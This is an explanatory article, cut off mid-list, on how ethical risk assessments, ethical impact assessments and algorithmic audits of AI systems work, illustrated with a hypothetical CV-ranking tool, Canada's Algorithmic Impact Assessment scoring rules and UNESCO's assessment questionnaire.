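# Ethical risk assessment, ethical impact assessment and algorithmic audit of AI systems

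## What an ethical assessment of an AI system is

An ethical assessment of an AI system is a structured examination of how the system affects people's rights, interests or values. Companies pay for assessments of their own products, the Canadian government requires its agencies to complete a checklist version, and journalists and academics carry them out without asking permission. Most of this work is called ethical risk assessment, ethical impact assessment or algorithmic audit, and people often use these names interchangeably. In *Examining the Black Box*, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, reported that social scientists, computer scientists, policymakers and the general public understood "algorithm audit" and "algorithmic impact assessment" differently. This confusion matters in practice because a system can pass one kind of assessment and still do damage that another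 kind would have caught.

A hypothetical employer receives 10,000 job applications a year, 6,000 from men and 4,000 from women. A software tool scores every CV against the vacancy and ranks the applicants. Recruiters work down the list from the top when inviting people to interview, so they may never read the applications near the bottom. *Algorithmic Bias and Risk Assessments*, by Hasan, Brown and colleagues, draws on several years of assessing systems for clients and describes similar software, which extracts information from CVs of differing layouts and feeds it to a ranking algorithm. If such software was trained on unbalanced data, it may base scores partly on a school name or hobby that correlates with an applicant's gender, race or class, possibly without anyone at the employer knowing.

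### The basic terms

A stakeholder is anyone whose rights or interests a system could affect. For the CV tool, the stakeholders are above all the applicants, but also the recruiters, the employer and the tool's makers. Hasan and colleagues pay most attention to the people a system operates on, who typically face the highest and most direct risk, but they also warn assessors to look for separate dangers to everyone else.

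Harm has a broad meaning in this field. Hasan and colleagues include injury to body or mind, loss of property, damaged trust, and any infringement of a moral right such as privacy or fair treatment, whether or not the law protects it. By that definition, the tool harms a woman if it marks her down for her gender, even if she would never have got the job. A risk is a possible harm, considered together with its likelihood and severity.

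An impact is an effect of the system on people, good or bad. The word implies causation, meaning that something changes for applicants because the employer brings in the tool. Watkins, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*, insist on distinguishing impacts from harms. Assessors record impacts in place of the harms people experience, in a form that an institution can measure and act on, and the record can differ greatly from the experience. For instance, a building project's effect on a city's tax base is easier to measure than its effect on a neighbourhood's feeling of community. Similarly, it is easier to count the women who got interviews through the CV tool than to record how it feels to apply for months and hear nothing.

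Assessors also need a yardstick to measure the system against. It may be a principle, a broad statement of value such as "treat applicants fairly". Few people object to such principles, but *Putting AI ethics to work* points out that people struggle to work out what fairness means in an actual decision. A standard is a set of written requirements detailed enough for someone to check whether a system or an organisation meets them. One requirement could be "Compare the interview rates of men and women every year and keep the results". The interview rate is a metric, a quantity that assessors calculate. A yardstick can also be a baseline, such as how applicants fared when recruiters read every CV themselves.

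An assessment is ex ante if it takes place before anyone puts the system into use, and ex post if it takes place afterwards. Ex ante assessors predict the system's effects from tests, design records and the history of similar systems. Ex post assessors can interview people and measure outcomes, but to work out what the system caused, they have to compare what happened with what would have happened if nobody had deployed it. Watkins and colleagues set out the case for each. Early assessment leaves time to change the design, while later assessment can find effects that nobody could foresee, which may well be the ones most worth knowing about.

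The last set of terms concerns who does the work. If the employer's own staff examine the CV tool, that is a first-party assessment. A consultancy that the employer hires to advise it is a second party. A third party is an independent assessor who acts on behalf of somebody else, such as the applicants or the public. (How independent an assessor can be when the employer pays the bill is a problem of its own.)

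### What each type asks

In an ethical risk assessment, assessors list the harms that a system might cause and rank them, usually by likelihood and severity, so that the organisation knows which to deal with first. For the CV tool, they would ask whether it might mark women down, rank good candidates with unusual careers too low, or leak applicants' personal details, and whether recruiters might trust its ranking too much. Benefits get less attention, because clients and regulators mostly want to hear about dangers. Hasan and colleagues think that assessors should still give benefits some weight, since a large gain in patient care, for example, could justify a modest loss of privacy.

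An ethical impact assessment examines a system's effects, good and bad, on everyone concerned, and the assessors usually try to involve those people in the work. If a tool were to replace human readers of applications, the assessors would ask before launch who is likely to gain interviews and who is likely to lose them. After a year, they could check what had happened. They would also ask applicants how they had experienced the change. An applicant might object to being ranked by a machine at all, which a comparison of outcomes for men and women would not reveal.

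An algorithmic audit examines whether a system, or the organisation behind it, meets a stated test, and reports the finding. *Impact Matters!* (2026) adopts a definition of audit as an independent assessment of a target against "articulated expectations". The expectations must be articulated because otherwise there is nothing to pass or fail. One auditor of the CV tool might ask whether men and women reach the interview stage at similar rates. That would be a bias audit, a narrow comparison of outputs across groups. As the Ada Lovelace Institute notes, a system that treats people alike by gender may still discriminate in some other way, or do harm unrelated to discrimination. Another auditor might check whether the employer keeps the commitments in its published AI principles, which would be an ethics-based audit.

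Authors disagree about how to distinguish ethical risk assessment, ethical impact assessment and algorithmic audit, and in practice the results of one are often used in another. Hasan and colleagues first assess the risks to decide which biases to test for, then use the test results to revise their view of the risks.

### Risk assessment came from engineering

Ethical risk assessment descends from quantitative risk analysis, much of which grew out of attempts to quantify the danger of nuclear power. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) first systematically quantified the probability of reactor accidents in the Reactor Safety Study, published in 1975. The NRC regards the study as the first full-scope use of probabilistic risk assessment, a method that considers both the probability of an accident and its possible consequences. The government recruited the nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen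 to produce the study. Because a reactor had thousands of safety components, he calculated probabilities for the many chains of component failures that could end in an accident and combined them into one estimate, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. He used fault trees, diagrams that trace an accident back to the failures that could cause it.

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, gave the idea a general form. To ask what the risk is, they argued, is to ask three things: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each possible scenario gets a triplet,

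(scenario, likelihood, consequence),

and the risk is the whole set of triplets.

This definition also applies outside reactors, and risk assessment spread to workplace safety, business and information security, becoming less precise as it did. The risk analyst Paté-Cornell distinguishes quantitative analysis, which gives numerical results, from qualitative assessment, which generally gives adjectives such as "small". According to *Putting AI ethics to work*, assessors often score risks or colour them like traffic lights, and many ethical frameworks for AI build on these models. The loss of precision is understandable, because the assessor of a new CV tool will rarely have data comparable to the growing body of reactor operating data that Rasmussen had.

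### Impact assessment came from environmental law

Ethical impact assessment descends from a document required by U.S. environmental law. The *National Environmental Policy Act of 1969*, which President Nixon signed on 1 January 1970, ordered federal agencies to attach a "detailed statement" to proposals for major actions that would significantly affect the environment. This later became known as the environmental impact statement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)*. The law now requires the statement to cover the proposal's foreseeable effects, its unavoidable adverse effects, a reasonable range of alternatives, and any harm that would come from doing nothing. Later impact assessments kept much of this, above all the comparison between a project and what would happen without it.

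The National Environmental Policy Act also has a weakness, because it obliges agencies to consider environmental effects but leaves them free to go ahead regardless. The Council on Environmental Quality, in *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026), restated that the law "does not mandate particular results" as it finished abolishing its own government-wide rules for preparing environmental impact statements. Agencies must still prepare the statements, because the act itself requires them. Clarke (2009), in a history of privacy assessment, describes the cynicism this weakness caused among people living near big projects, who saw that an agency could produce a statement, gloss over the problems and build anyway. Environmental impact assessment was meant to remedy this by emphasizing the process, including public consultation and review, and treating the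 statement as only its final product.

Privacy specialists borrowed the model. Clarke traces the term "privacy impact assessment" to a local ordinance in Berkeley, California, reproduced in a 1973 book, but the practice took hold only from the mid-1990s, with privacy commissioners in Canada and New Zealand among the early movers. Under the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), an organisation that plans to process personal data in a way likely to put people's rights at high risk must first carry out a data protection impact assessment. It must describe the processing, show that it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people's rights and freedoms, and set out how it will address them. The third step is a risk assessment within what the law calls an impact assessment, which helps to explain why people confuse the two. Algorithmic impact assessment followed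 in 2018. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) credits it to Reisman and colleagues, who modelled it on environmental assessment.

### Two unrelated meanings of "audit"

The word "audit" is more familiar from finance. An auditor who is not involved in a company's day-to-day management gathers evidence about its accounts and judges that evidence against published rules, such as the International Financial Reporting Standards. The auditor works out where misreporting is likely, designs tests, treats what the company supplies with suspicion, and gives an opinion. This is possible only if the company has kept records and lets the auditor see them.

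The other source is a kind of experiment that *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) traces to the 1940s and 1950s, when American civic groups worked with researchers to document racial discrimination that no statute yet forbade. By the 1970s the federal housing department was sponsoring large studies in which real people went looking for homes, and these found discrimination against Black renters and buyers across the country. Later, researchers invented job applicants, posted employers CVs that matched in everything except a signal of race or gender, and counted the replies. In the best-known study of this type, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements with four CVs each, and employers called back Black applicants less often than white applicants who were otherwise equal.

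The method gives clear evidence about a small part of the process. Vecchione and colleagues cite a review of more than 100 audit studies of racial discrimination in hiring, of which only 13 followed applicants as far as a job offer. Those 13 studies found substantial further discrimination after the first callback.

Computer scientists adopted both the method and its name. *The right to audit and power asymmetries in algorithm auditing* (2023) dates the first papers on algorithm audits to about ten years earlier. Some researchers replaced the fictitious applicants with fake user accounts, known as sock puppets, and watched how a platform treated them. Regulators and accountants kept using "audit" in the financial sense, and the two meanings now appear side by side. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines an audit as a systematic evaluation that typically checks compliance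 with predefined standards. Its first example is the news organisation ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The definition comes from the accounting tradition, but the investigation is much closer to the experimenters' work, because ProPublica's reporters were outsiders looking for racial bias.

The two kinds of auditor would examine the employer's CV tool in very different ways. The first would have the employer's consent or a regulator's powers, and would read the design documents and system logs, talk to the recruiters, and report whether what they found conformed to a written standard. The second could work from outside the company, sending in pairs of applications that were identical except for a man's or a woman's name and recording who got an interview.

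## How ethical risk assessment finds, scores and ranks possible harms

Hasan and colleagues divide an ethical risk assessment into two stages. Assessors first list every harm they can think of, then decide which matter most. Separating the stages makes it less likely that someone will dismiss a harm before the team has looked at it properly. The team ranks the harms because it never has the time or money to study everything on a long list to the same depth.

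The five authors developed the process over about four years of client work for BABL AI, a consultancy that sells risk and bias assessments. They disclose this interest, which is relevant to their claim that such assessments are "absolutely critical". Confidentiality agreements kept them from describing real clients, so they invented their examples but based the main features on real assessments. Their account is therefore good evidence of how practitioners work, but it contains no results showing whether the clients' systems did less harm afterwards.

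### Listing harms without judging them

The assessors first agree with the client which algorithms and datasets to examine, how much of the client's own testing they can reuse, and which findings, if any, will become public. They then draw up a preliminary list of harms from academic research on similar technology and press reports of people's experiences with it. They add to the list by talking to end users, designers, developers and support staff.

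For the CV tool, applicants may describe harms that its designers did not think of. Recruiters are worth interviewing too, since they use the ranking to make decisions. Assessors would want to know what training the recruiters have had and how they read the scores. A recruiter might assume that the applicant ranked 400th is unqualified, when the ranking means only that the software scored 399 people higher.

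Finding a source of risk can also reveal who is exposed to it. Hasan and colleagues give the example of police face recognition that relies on a database of mugshots, most of them of people of colour. Assessors who know this can see that people of colour are especially vulnerable to a false match. Similarly, if the CV tool gives low scores to anyone with a gap in employment, the assessors should separately consider parents returning to work and people who have been ill.

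By the end of this stage, the list for the CV tool should include obvious dangers, such as wrongly rejecting good applicants, and less obvious ones. For example, the software might infer that someone has a disability from clues such as a long gap in employment or voluntary work for a patients' charity. Some entries will be far-fetched, but the assessors leave them in for now.

### Scoring harms against the alternative without AI

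Before calculating anything, the assessors trace each harm to the product feature that mainly causes it and ask how far the product's purpose depends on that feature. Wrongful rejection comes from the ranking itself, which is the CV tool's purpose. The inference about disability might come from a component that analyses hobbies and voluntary work. If the tool ranks applicants almost as well without that component, the employer can have it removed.

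For each type of harm, Hasan and colleagues then estimate how bad it would be and how likely it is, and multiply the two:

expected risk = magnitude × likelihood

Kaplan and Garrick's triplets kept likelihood and consequence separate. Multiplying them makes harms easy to rank, but a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance can then get the same score.

The assessors repeat the calculation for the closest alternative that does not use AI. Human drivers also hit pedestrians, so if a driverless car hits fewer, physical injury becomes a less pressing concern. Even then, Hasan and colleagues would count the harm as significant if the car's vision system made it more likely than a human-driven car to hit people of colour.

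The following figures for the CV tool are invented. Severity runs from 1 to 5, and likelihood is the chance that any one applicant suffers the harm.

| Harm | Severity | Likelihood with the tool | Likelihood with human screening | Risk with the tool | Risk with human screening | Excess risk from the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful rejection | 3 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.45 | −0.15 |
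| Inferring a disability | 5 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.05 | +0.15 |

Wrongful rejection has the higher raw score, at 0.30 against 0.20 for inferences about disability. But inferences about disability come first if the harms are ranked by how much the tool increases them compared with recruiters reading every CV. Among the employer's 10,000 applicants, the tool would wrongly reject 1,000 people, down from 1,500 under human screening, and would infer a disability in 400 cases, up from 100.

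Hasan and colleagues use both the raw score and the comparison, but give no formula for combining them. That seems right, because the two rankings suit different decisions. An employer deciding whether to buy the tool needs to know what would change, so they should look at the excess. An employer already using it who wants to reduce harm should also look at the raw score, since 1,000 good applicants are still losing out.

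The comparison depends heavily on which alternative the assessors choose, and a vendor has an interest in comparing its product with a weak one. A 0.15 likelihood of wrongful rejection might describe tired recruiters skimming hundreds of CVs a day. If the employer could train its recruiters and give them a clear marking scheme, the likelihood might fall to 0.08 and the risk to 0.24, which is lower than the tool's 0.30.

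### How the scores guide a bias test, and how the test changes them

The technical team can't test software for everything, so it uses the risk assessment to decide which errors to look for, which groups to compare and what data to collect. If wrongful rejection ranks high, the testers should find out how often the CV tool gives well-qualified people a low rank, and whether this happens more often to some groups. If disability ranks high, they could add or remove hints of a disability in a set of CVs and see whether the scores change.

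Hasan and colleagues want test data that resembles the data the system will process in use, contains enough examples of the relevant groups, and includes self-reported race, gender and similar attributes. If the test data consists of CVs, real ones are best because artificial ones can differ from them in subtle ways. Small vendors often cannot get real CVs with this information, so they may have to write artificial ones, which makes it even more important to know which failures to test for.

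If the risk assessment shows that the testing plan agreed with the client is too narrow, the assessors can propose more tests. Once the client has agreed to a revised plan, neither side changes it. The assessors also limit changes to the data. When a dataset is small, adding or removing a few records can change the result, so ideally one group would choose the data and another would run the tests. The team at BABL AI was too small for that, so it finalized each dataset before testing began and allowed later changes only if it repeated and documented the discussion that had led to the original choice.

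Assessors then use the test results to update the ranking. Suppose testers find that the CV tool infers a disability for one applicant in 100 rather than four. The risk falls from 0.20 to 0.05, the same as with human screening. Hasan and colleagues say that assessors can finish ranking the harms only once they have the test results.

Some harms need a remedy unrelated to the algorithm. In the experience of Hasan and colleagues, harm to users often came from misunderstandings that clear communication at the right moment could have prevented. A company may also ignore the advice it has paid for, and they warn that without serious commitment from the client, an assessment "may come to nothing".

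### Canada's scored questionnaire

A government with many systems needs a quicker and more uniform method than a consultancy that can spend weeks on one client's product. Canada uses a questionnaire that produces a score, called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. Since April 2019, its Directive on Automated Decision-Making has applied to federal systems that make or support administrative decisions about people, such as decisions on benefits or visas. The department responsible must complete the assessment and publish the results before it puts the system into use.

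Despite its name, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (updated in May 2026) accurately calls the questionnaire "a mandatory risk assessment tool". *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023) covers a similarly named American questionnaire, which was meant to help federal agencies "begin to assess risk" from automated decisions.

Officials answer 65 questions about risk, and their answers add up to a raw impact score of at most 169 points. Questions about the data the system uses carry the most points (55), followed by those about its impact on people and the environment (52), the project (22), the system (17), the algorithm (15) and the type of decision (8). Another 41 questions cover consultation and measures to reduce risk, such as checks on data quality, ways to challenge a decision, and privacy protection. These answers add up to a mitigation score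 of at most 77 points.

Officials deduct 15% from the raw impact score if the mitigation score is at least 80% of its maximum. A lower mitigation score has no effect. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, determines which of four levels the system falls into, and each level has its own duties.

The rules on human decisions and approval in the table below come from the April 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The rules on expert review come from the Government of Canada's more recent *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*.

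| Level | Score | Expert review before use | Final decision | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: little to no impact | 0–25% | None | No human needed | No special approval |
| II: moderate impact | 26–50% | At least one expert | No human needed | No special approval |
| III: high impact | 51–75% | At least one expert | A human must decide | Deputy head of the department |
| IV: very high impact | 76–100% | At least two experts | A human must decide | Treasury Board |

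The Government of Canada amended its Directive on Automated Decision-Making on 24 June 2025, partly to make senior officials more accountable, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. A consultation draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), had proposed that an assistant deputy minister approve systems at Levels I and II, and had kept the rule that a human must make the final decision at Levels III and IV.

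Suppose a system has a raw impact score of 90. That is 53% of the maximum of 169, which puts the system in Level III. If the department scores 62 of the 77 mitigation points, just over 80%, it can deduct 15% of the raw score, which leaves 76.5. That is 45% of the maximum, so the system drops to Level II. Under the 2023 rules, the department would then no longer need the deputy head's approval or a human to make each final decision. With 61 mitigation points, the department would get no deduction and the system would stay in Level III.

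A department can therefore avoid some safeguards by adopting others. This is somewhat reasonable, since a department that earns 62 points has taken most of the measures on the list. But good data and strong privacy protection are not substitutes for an official who can look at an unusual case and disagree with the computer's result.

Adding up the points causes a more serious problem. A system could in principle score the full 52 points for its impact and the full 8 for the type of decision, but nothing elsewhere. Its 60 points would be 36% of the maximum, which would place it in Level II. This is an extreme case, since real systems will nearly always pick up points in other areas. Still, tidy data don't make a system that could ruin someone's life less dangerous. Hasan and colleagues' method has a different weakness, but it would still list the severe harm separately. The Canadian score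 also doesn't subtract the risks of the human process that the system replaces.

Officials who do not know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score, so on a risk question their ignorance makes a system look safer. Expert reviewers offer some protection, because they must check the answers against the available evidence and confirm the level before continuing the review. But systems in Level I get no expert review, so no outsider has to check the answers, even when officials' ignorance is what put a system there.

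### What the published assessments reveal

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers a federal system that helps officials decide which claims to work on first. The system has a raw impact score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29. The mitigation score is too low to earn a deduction, so the final score is also 30, which places the system in Level I. At that level, the document lists "None" under expert review, public notice and Gender-based Analysis Plus, a federal method for examining effects on different groups of people.

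The World Privacy Forum (2024), a privacy research group, found only 22 published assessments in August 2024, more than five years after the directive took effect. Nearly half covered systems at the immigration department, according to its *AI Governance on the Ground*. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute mentions immigration decisions about whether refugees can legally work and whether people must live apart from their spouses or children.

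Comparing the 22 assessments with the 409 systems in the AI register that the government published in November 2025 would be unfair, because the counts are more than a year apart and the directive covers only systems that make or support administrative decisions about people. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) found that 86% of the systems in the register were for internal use. They did not examine the assessments, but they remark that how well impact assessments work depends on an institution's incentives and on how it carries them out.

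The result also depends on who fills in the questionnaire. The World Privacy Forum reported that IT departments often handled the early assessments. IT staff may know a system's data well but know much less about how a refusal affects a family. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat now recommends a team with a mix of expertise. It also tells departments to complete the questionnaire twice, at the start of the design phase and again just before launch, so that the published version describes the system they built.

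The government's own reviewers have found faults too. Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, in *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, identified gaps in the disclosure of expert reviews and in the timing of publication. Timing is important because an assessment that appears after launch comes too late for anyone outside government to object to the design. (Theirs was a report for consultation, and not the government's official position.)

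The questionnaire has grown since an earlier version on the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's website, which had 51 risk questions worth 126 points and 34 mitigation questions worth 46. A raw score of 40 is 32% of the old maximum (Level II) but 24% of the new one (Level I), so anyone comparing assessments from different years needs to know which version the department used.

None of these counts measures whether the scores predict harm. Testing that would require following systems at each level for several years to see whether those with high scores had more complaints, reversed decisions or proven errors than those with low scores.

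### Are the numbers real?

The most obvious objection to scoring is that assessors make up the probabilities, often from little more than a few interviews and news stories. In the invented example, wrongful rejection scored 0.30 and inferring a disability scored 0.20. If the true likelihood of inferring a disability were 0.07 instead of 0.04, its score would be 0.35 and it would rank above wrongful rejection. Few assessors could tell a likelihood of 0.04 from one of 0.07 before anyone has tested the software.

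Severity is harder to score because no test can measure it. When the assessors multiply severity scores of 3 and 5 by likelihoods, they treat inferring a disability as exactly five-thirds as bad as wrongful rejection, though they probably meant only that it is worse. If they considered it three times as bad, its risk score would be 0.36 and it would rank first. Applicants with disabilities might well consider it that bad, and the assessors are unlikely to have asked many of them.

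Assessors can reply that rough numbers are useful when reported with their uncertainty. For example, they could estimate the likelihood of inferring a disability at 0.02 to 0.08, which puts the risk between 0.10 and 0.40. This range includes the 0.30 for wrongful rejection, so they do not yet know which risk is greater, and this is one of the first things to test. After launch, records can replace more of the guesses. The Government of Canada's draft would have had departments document complaints, unexpected effects and cases in which staff overruled the system, and use these records to correct problems.

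Risk scores that leave out probabilities still involve guesswork. Canada's questionnaire adds up points without multiplying by a likelihood, but officials had to decide how many points each answer deserves. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, they did this by judging each question's significance relative to the others. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* reported early criticism that people could interpret the score in different ways. The World Privacy Forum warned that such scores can create new risks when people miscalculate or misread them.

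These replies justify using scores to decide what to investigate next, but not treating a score of 0.30 as a measurement or letting a single point determine whether a person must review someone's case.

### Can a right be traded for a benefit?

In the example, the CV tool lowers the risk of wrongful rejection by 0.15 and raises the risk of inferring a disability by 0.15. This means 300 more people would have private facts about their health inferred without their consent, but the two changes add up to zero, so someone who summed them might conclude that applicants as a group are no worse off. Many people think a right to privacy protects against exactly this kind of calculation. Better job prospects for other applicants do not compensate someone whose employer has found out about an illness.

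Hasan and colleagues use the scores to rank harms rather than adding them up in this way, so the disability problem would stay on the list however many wrongful rejections the tool prevented. But they accept some trade-offs, such as a modest loss of privacy for a large benefit. They have to make an ethical judgement about whether a loss is modest, because the multiplication can't settle that.

A better safeguard is to make some requirements apply regardless of the score. Canada's directive does this in part by requiring departments, at every level, to consult their lawyers, test and monitor the system's results, and give people any available means of challenging a decision. An employer could similarly prohibit its CV tool from ever inferring a disability, and use the scores only to rank the remaining harms.

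### Who bears the harm?

An overall likelihood can hide very different effects on different people. Suppose the tool wrongly rejects 1,000 applicants, 300 men and 700 women. Human screening wrongly rejected 15% of each group, or 900 men and 600 women. The tool has cut the total by a third but increased the number of women wrongly rejected from 600 to 700.

| Applicants | Wrongly rejected by human screeners | Wrongly rejected with the tool | Excess risk from the tool (severity 3) |
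|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 men | 900 (15%) | 300 (5%) | −0.30 |
| 4,000 women | 600 (15%) | 700 (17.5%) | +0.075 |
| All 10,000 | 1,500 (15%) | 1,000 (10%) | −0.15 |

The remedy is to score each group separately, which is one reason Hasan and colleagues insist on combining risk assessment with a bias test. In Canada, the impact questions cover how well a system performs for people with different identities, and systems above Level I also require a Gender-based Analysis Plus. But assessors can only score groups they have thought of and have data on. A tool could treat men and women equally well and still fail older women who have changed careers, and no one would notice unless testers checked that group.

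### What about effects that are certain?

Some of the most important effects of the CV tool are bound to happen, because they are what the employer bought it for. The tool will score every applicant, and many applications will never be read by a person. An assessor who asks only what could go wrong may leave these effects out, because the employer doesn't see them as failures.

The arithmetic can include them, at least on paper. The assessors could treat the loss of a human reader as a harm with a likelihood of 1. With the lowest severity, 1, it would score 1.00, more than three times the score for wrongful rejection, and few people would agree that it matters that much more. The assessors could lower the severity until the ranking looked reasonable, but then they would be choosing the number to fit a conclusion they had already reached.

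It makes more sense to describe certain effects separately, including who gains and who loses, than to rank them. Hasan and colleagues' broad search for harms could reveal such effects, especially if the assessors interview applicants. The employer should still decide whether it is acceptable for a machine to sort people's job applications before anyone ranks the ways the plan might fail, because that question is about the whole plan.

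## How ethical impact assessment forecasts and measures effects on people

Ethical impact assessors examine the whole plan before considering how it might fail. They establish what the system is for, consult the people concerned, forecast the effects, weigh those effects against stated values, propose changes and publish their findings. After launch, they should measure the system's actual effects.

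*A framework for the ethical impact assessment of information technology* (Wright, 2010) is an early statement of this method. Wright meant it for any policy, service, project or programme that involves information technology. He built it on four principles that the ethicists Beauchamp and Childress had set out for medicine (respect people's autonomy, do no harm, do good, be just) and added a section on privacy and data protection. He explains the values under these headings and lists questions for the developer or policymaker to consider in consultation with stakeholders.

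The questions make the principles more concrete. Under autonomy, for example, an assessor could ask the employer whether an applicant can refuse the CV tool and still get the job. But the medical principles fit some projects better than others. A doctor owes every patient care, while an employer with 10,000 applicants must reject most of them, so a duty to do good gives the employer little guidance. Wright also puts his questions to the people who want to build the system, so the result depends heavily on who else takes part.

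### Deciding whether to use AI at all

UNESCO's *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023) is a much longer questionnaire, based on a recommendation on AI ethics that the UN agency's 193 member states adopted in 2021. It is mainly for government officials who buy AI systems, though companies can use it on their own products. Officials should start it during the design phase, so their answers can influence the choice of supplier and the terms of the contract.

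In the first part, scoping, officials describe the system, its aim and its users, and record whether users can opt out of its output, challenge it or reverse it. They then consider proportionality, meaning whether the aim justifies the means. They state whether they have thought carefully about options that don't involve an algorithm and, if so, why they prefer AI. They also consider whether a simpler kind of AI would do. They must check whether anyone could use the system for mass surveillance or social scoring (rating people on their general behaviour), both of which the recommendation rules out. If a decision is hard to reverse, or a matter of life and death, a human has to make it.

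These questions can change a project. Suppose an employer says it needs the CV tool because its recruiters cannot read 10,000 CVs. An assessor might find that 3,000 of the applicants lack a licence that the job legally requires. One question on the application form would screen them out, and the recruiters might manage the other 7,000. The employer may still prefer the tool, but it would have to explain why.

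Next, the team works out who will be consulted and who has the final say. UNESCO borrows an exercise from the Alan Turing Institute in which team members consider how their own backgrounds might limit what they notice. The team then writes a plan for involving stakeholders, which must cover who needs the tool most, who has the least power to influence its development, and how much stakeholders' views will affect the outcome. Having to answer that last question makes it harder to treat the consultation as a formality, provided somebody outside the project reads the answer.

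Buyers often know too little about a system to complete the questionnaire themselves. In one of UNESCO's examples, a team does not own the data and does not yet know exactly what the system will look like. It can answer most of the scoping questions and send most of the rest to the companies bidding for the contract. Their answers may then help decide who wins, which gives bidders a reason to play down problems. A bidder that looked hard for harms and reported them could lose to one that never looked, unless officials ask for evidence and give credit for disclosing problems.

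### Safeguards and effects

The second part has seven sections, each covering one or more principles from the recommendation. They deal with safety, fair treatment of different groups, sustainability, privacy, oversight by humans, how open and accountable the project is, and how much the public knows about AI.

In the first half of each section, officials answer questions about procedure, such as whether anyone has tested the algorithm on different groups or whether people can appeal a decision. In the second half, they fill in tables of the good and bad effects the system could have where they plan to use it.

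The first half is close to an audit, because it checks whether the project has the safeguards that the principles call for. The second half forecasts the project's effects. The section on accountability shows why UNESCO needs both. Its procedural questions include whether people can appeal and who reviews complaints. Its example of a bad effect is having too few staff to handle those appeals, so that people never get an explanation or a remedy. A department could truthfully report that it has an appeals process while hundreds of people wait months for a reply.

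A system can also have good effects but poor safeguards. The CV tool might happen to raise the number of disabled people who get interviews even though nobody at the employer can explain or override its rankings. If an update reversed that gain, the employer would have no way to notice or correct the problem.

For each good effect, officials estimate how significant it is, whom it reaches, how long it lasts and how likely it is. One of UNESCO's examples is software that spots discriminatory language used by hiring managers in interviews. For each bad effect, officials also rate its remediability, which is how easily the people harmed could get back to where they were before. The ratings come largely from human rights impact assessment, which companies use to examine how their business affects people's rights. But UNESCO goes beyond human rights by including effects on the environment and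 other living things.

Suppose the employer now plans to add a video stage. Every applicant would have to record answers to three questions on camera, and software would score the recordings. One of the procedural questions is whether the team has checked that people with disabilities can use the system, and the examples include screen readers and colour-blind-friendly palettes. A team thinking about buttons and colours might answer yes without realising that someone with a stammer may not want software to score their speech. The table of bad effects gives the team a second chance to think of this. A completed entry might look like this:

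| What officials assess | Possible answer for the video stage |
|---|---|
| Bad effect | Some disabled people decide not to apply |
| Gravity | Serious (the second lowest of four levels) |
| Who is affected | Disabled people looking for work, and their families |
| Timescale | Short-term for one vacancy, long-term if other employers copy the idea |
| Remediability | Low, because the employer will not know who stayed away |
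| Likelihood | High |
| Extra measures | Let anyone answer by phone or in writing, without giving a reason |
| When to stop using the system | If applications from people who declare a disability fall by a quarter |

UNESCO provides no formula for turning these answers into a total, so a low overall score cannot hide a grave harm, as it can in Canada's questionnaire. But it also offers no way to settle the disagreement when two officials rate the same harm differently. UNESCO concedes that severity ratings reflect "the arbitrary judgement of project teams". Apart from ruling out certain uses, it sets no level of harm at which a team must abandon a project. It encourages governments to publish completed assessments and tells teams to revisit their answers regularly after launch, but it cannot enforce either.

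### What 38 instruments have in common

By the time this questionnaire appeared, organisations had plenty of others to choose from. In *A systematic review of artificial intelligence impact assessments*, Stahl, Antoniou and colleagues (2023) tried to find all the publicly available ones. They searched four academic databases, checked the top 50 results from three search engines, followed up references, and wrote to 242 organisations and eight mailing lists. By September 2021, they had found 181 documents.

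Only 38 of the documents were AI impact assessments that someone could carry out. Most of the others either discussed such assessments without explaining how to do one, or used AI to help with a different kind of assessment, such as an environmental one. Of the 38, academic institutions produced 16, public bodies 9, companies and industry groups 5, civil society organisations 5, and standards or professional bodies 3. They ranged from elaborate manuals to short blog posts.

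The reviewers labelled passages in every document by topic, such as purpose, timing or method. They first tested the labels on two prominent documents to see whether different people applied them the same way. Agreement between the lead coder and the others, corrected for chance, was between 0.65 and 0.79, where 1 is perfect. That is respectable for such varied material, but some of the labelling still depended on individual judgement.

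Most of the instruments divide the work into phases, rely on a list of questions, involve stakeholders and suggest ways of reducing harm. They also recommend repeating the assessment as the system changes. Human rights come up most often, followed by ethical concerns such as bias and fairness, and by privacy. Safety and security get less attention, the environment less still, and effects on jobs hardly any. Only one instrument distinguishes short-, medium- and long-term risks.

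The assessments differ in scope. Some cover "algorithms", which taken literally would include almost all software, while others cover only machine learning. Only some produce a numerical score. Few mention any penalty for skipping the assessment. The reasons given for doing one are usually benefits to the organisation, such as better products, public trust or an advantage over competitors. As Stahl and colleagues observe, this incentive works only when the organisation's interests coincide with other people's, and a system can endanger human rights without harming its owner.

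From the 38 instruments, the reviewers put together a baseline process. An organisation can reorder the steps or skip some of them:

1. Decide who is responsible for the system and who for the assessment, and describe the system's purpose, technology and expected benefits.
2. Ask whether the system will have any social impact. If it won't, stop here.
3. Identify the groups that the system may affect, and find people who can legitimately speak for them at every later step.
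4. Look for an existing assessment that suits the technology.
5. List the issues that the system may raise, and choose metrics for them.
6. Connect the assessment to work the organisation already does, such as risk management.
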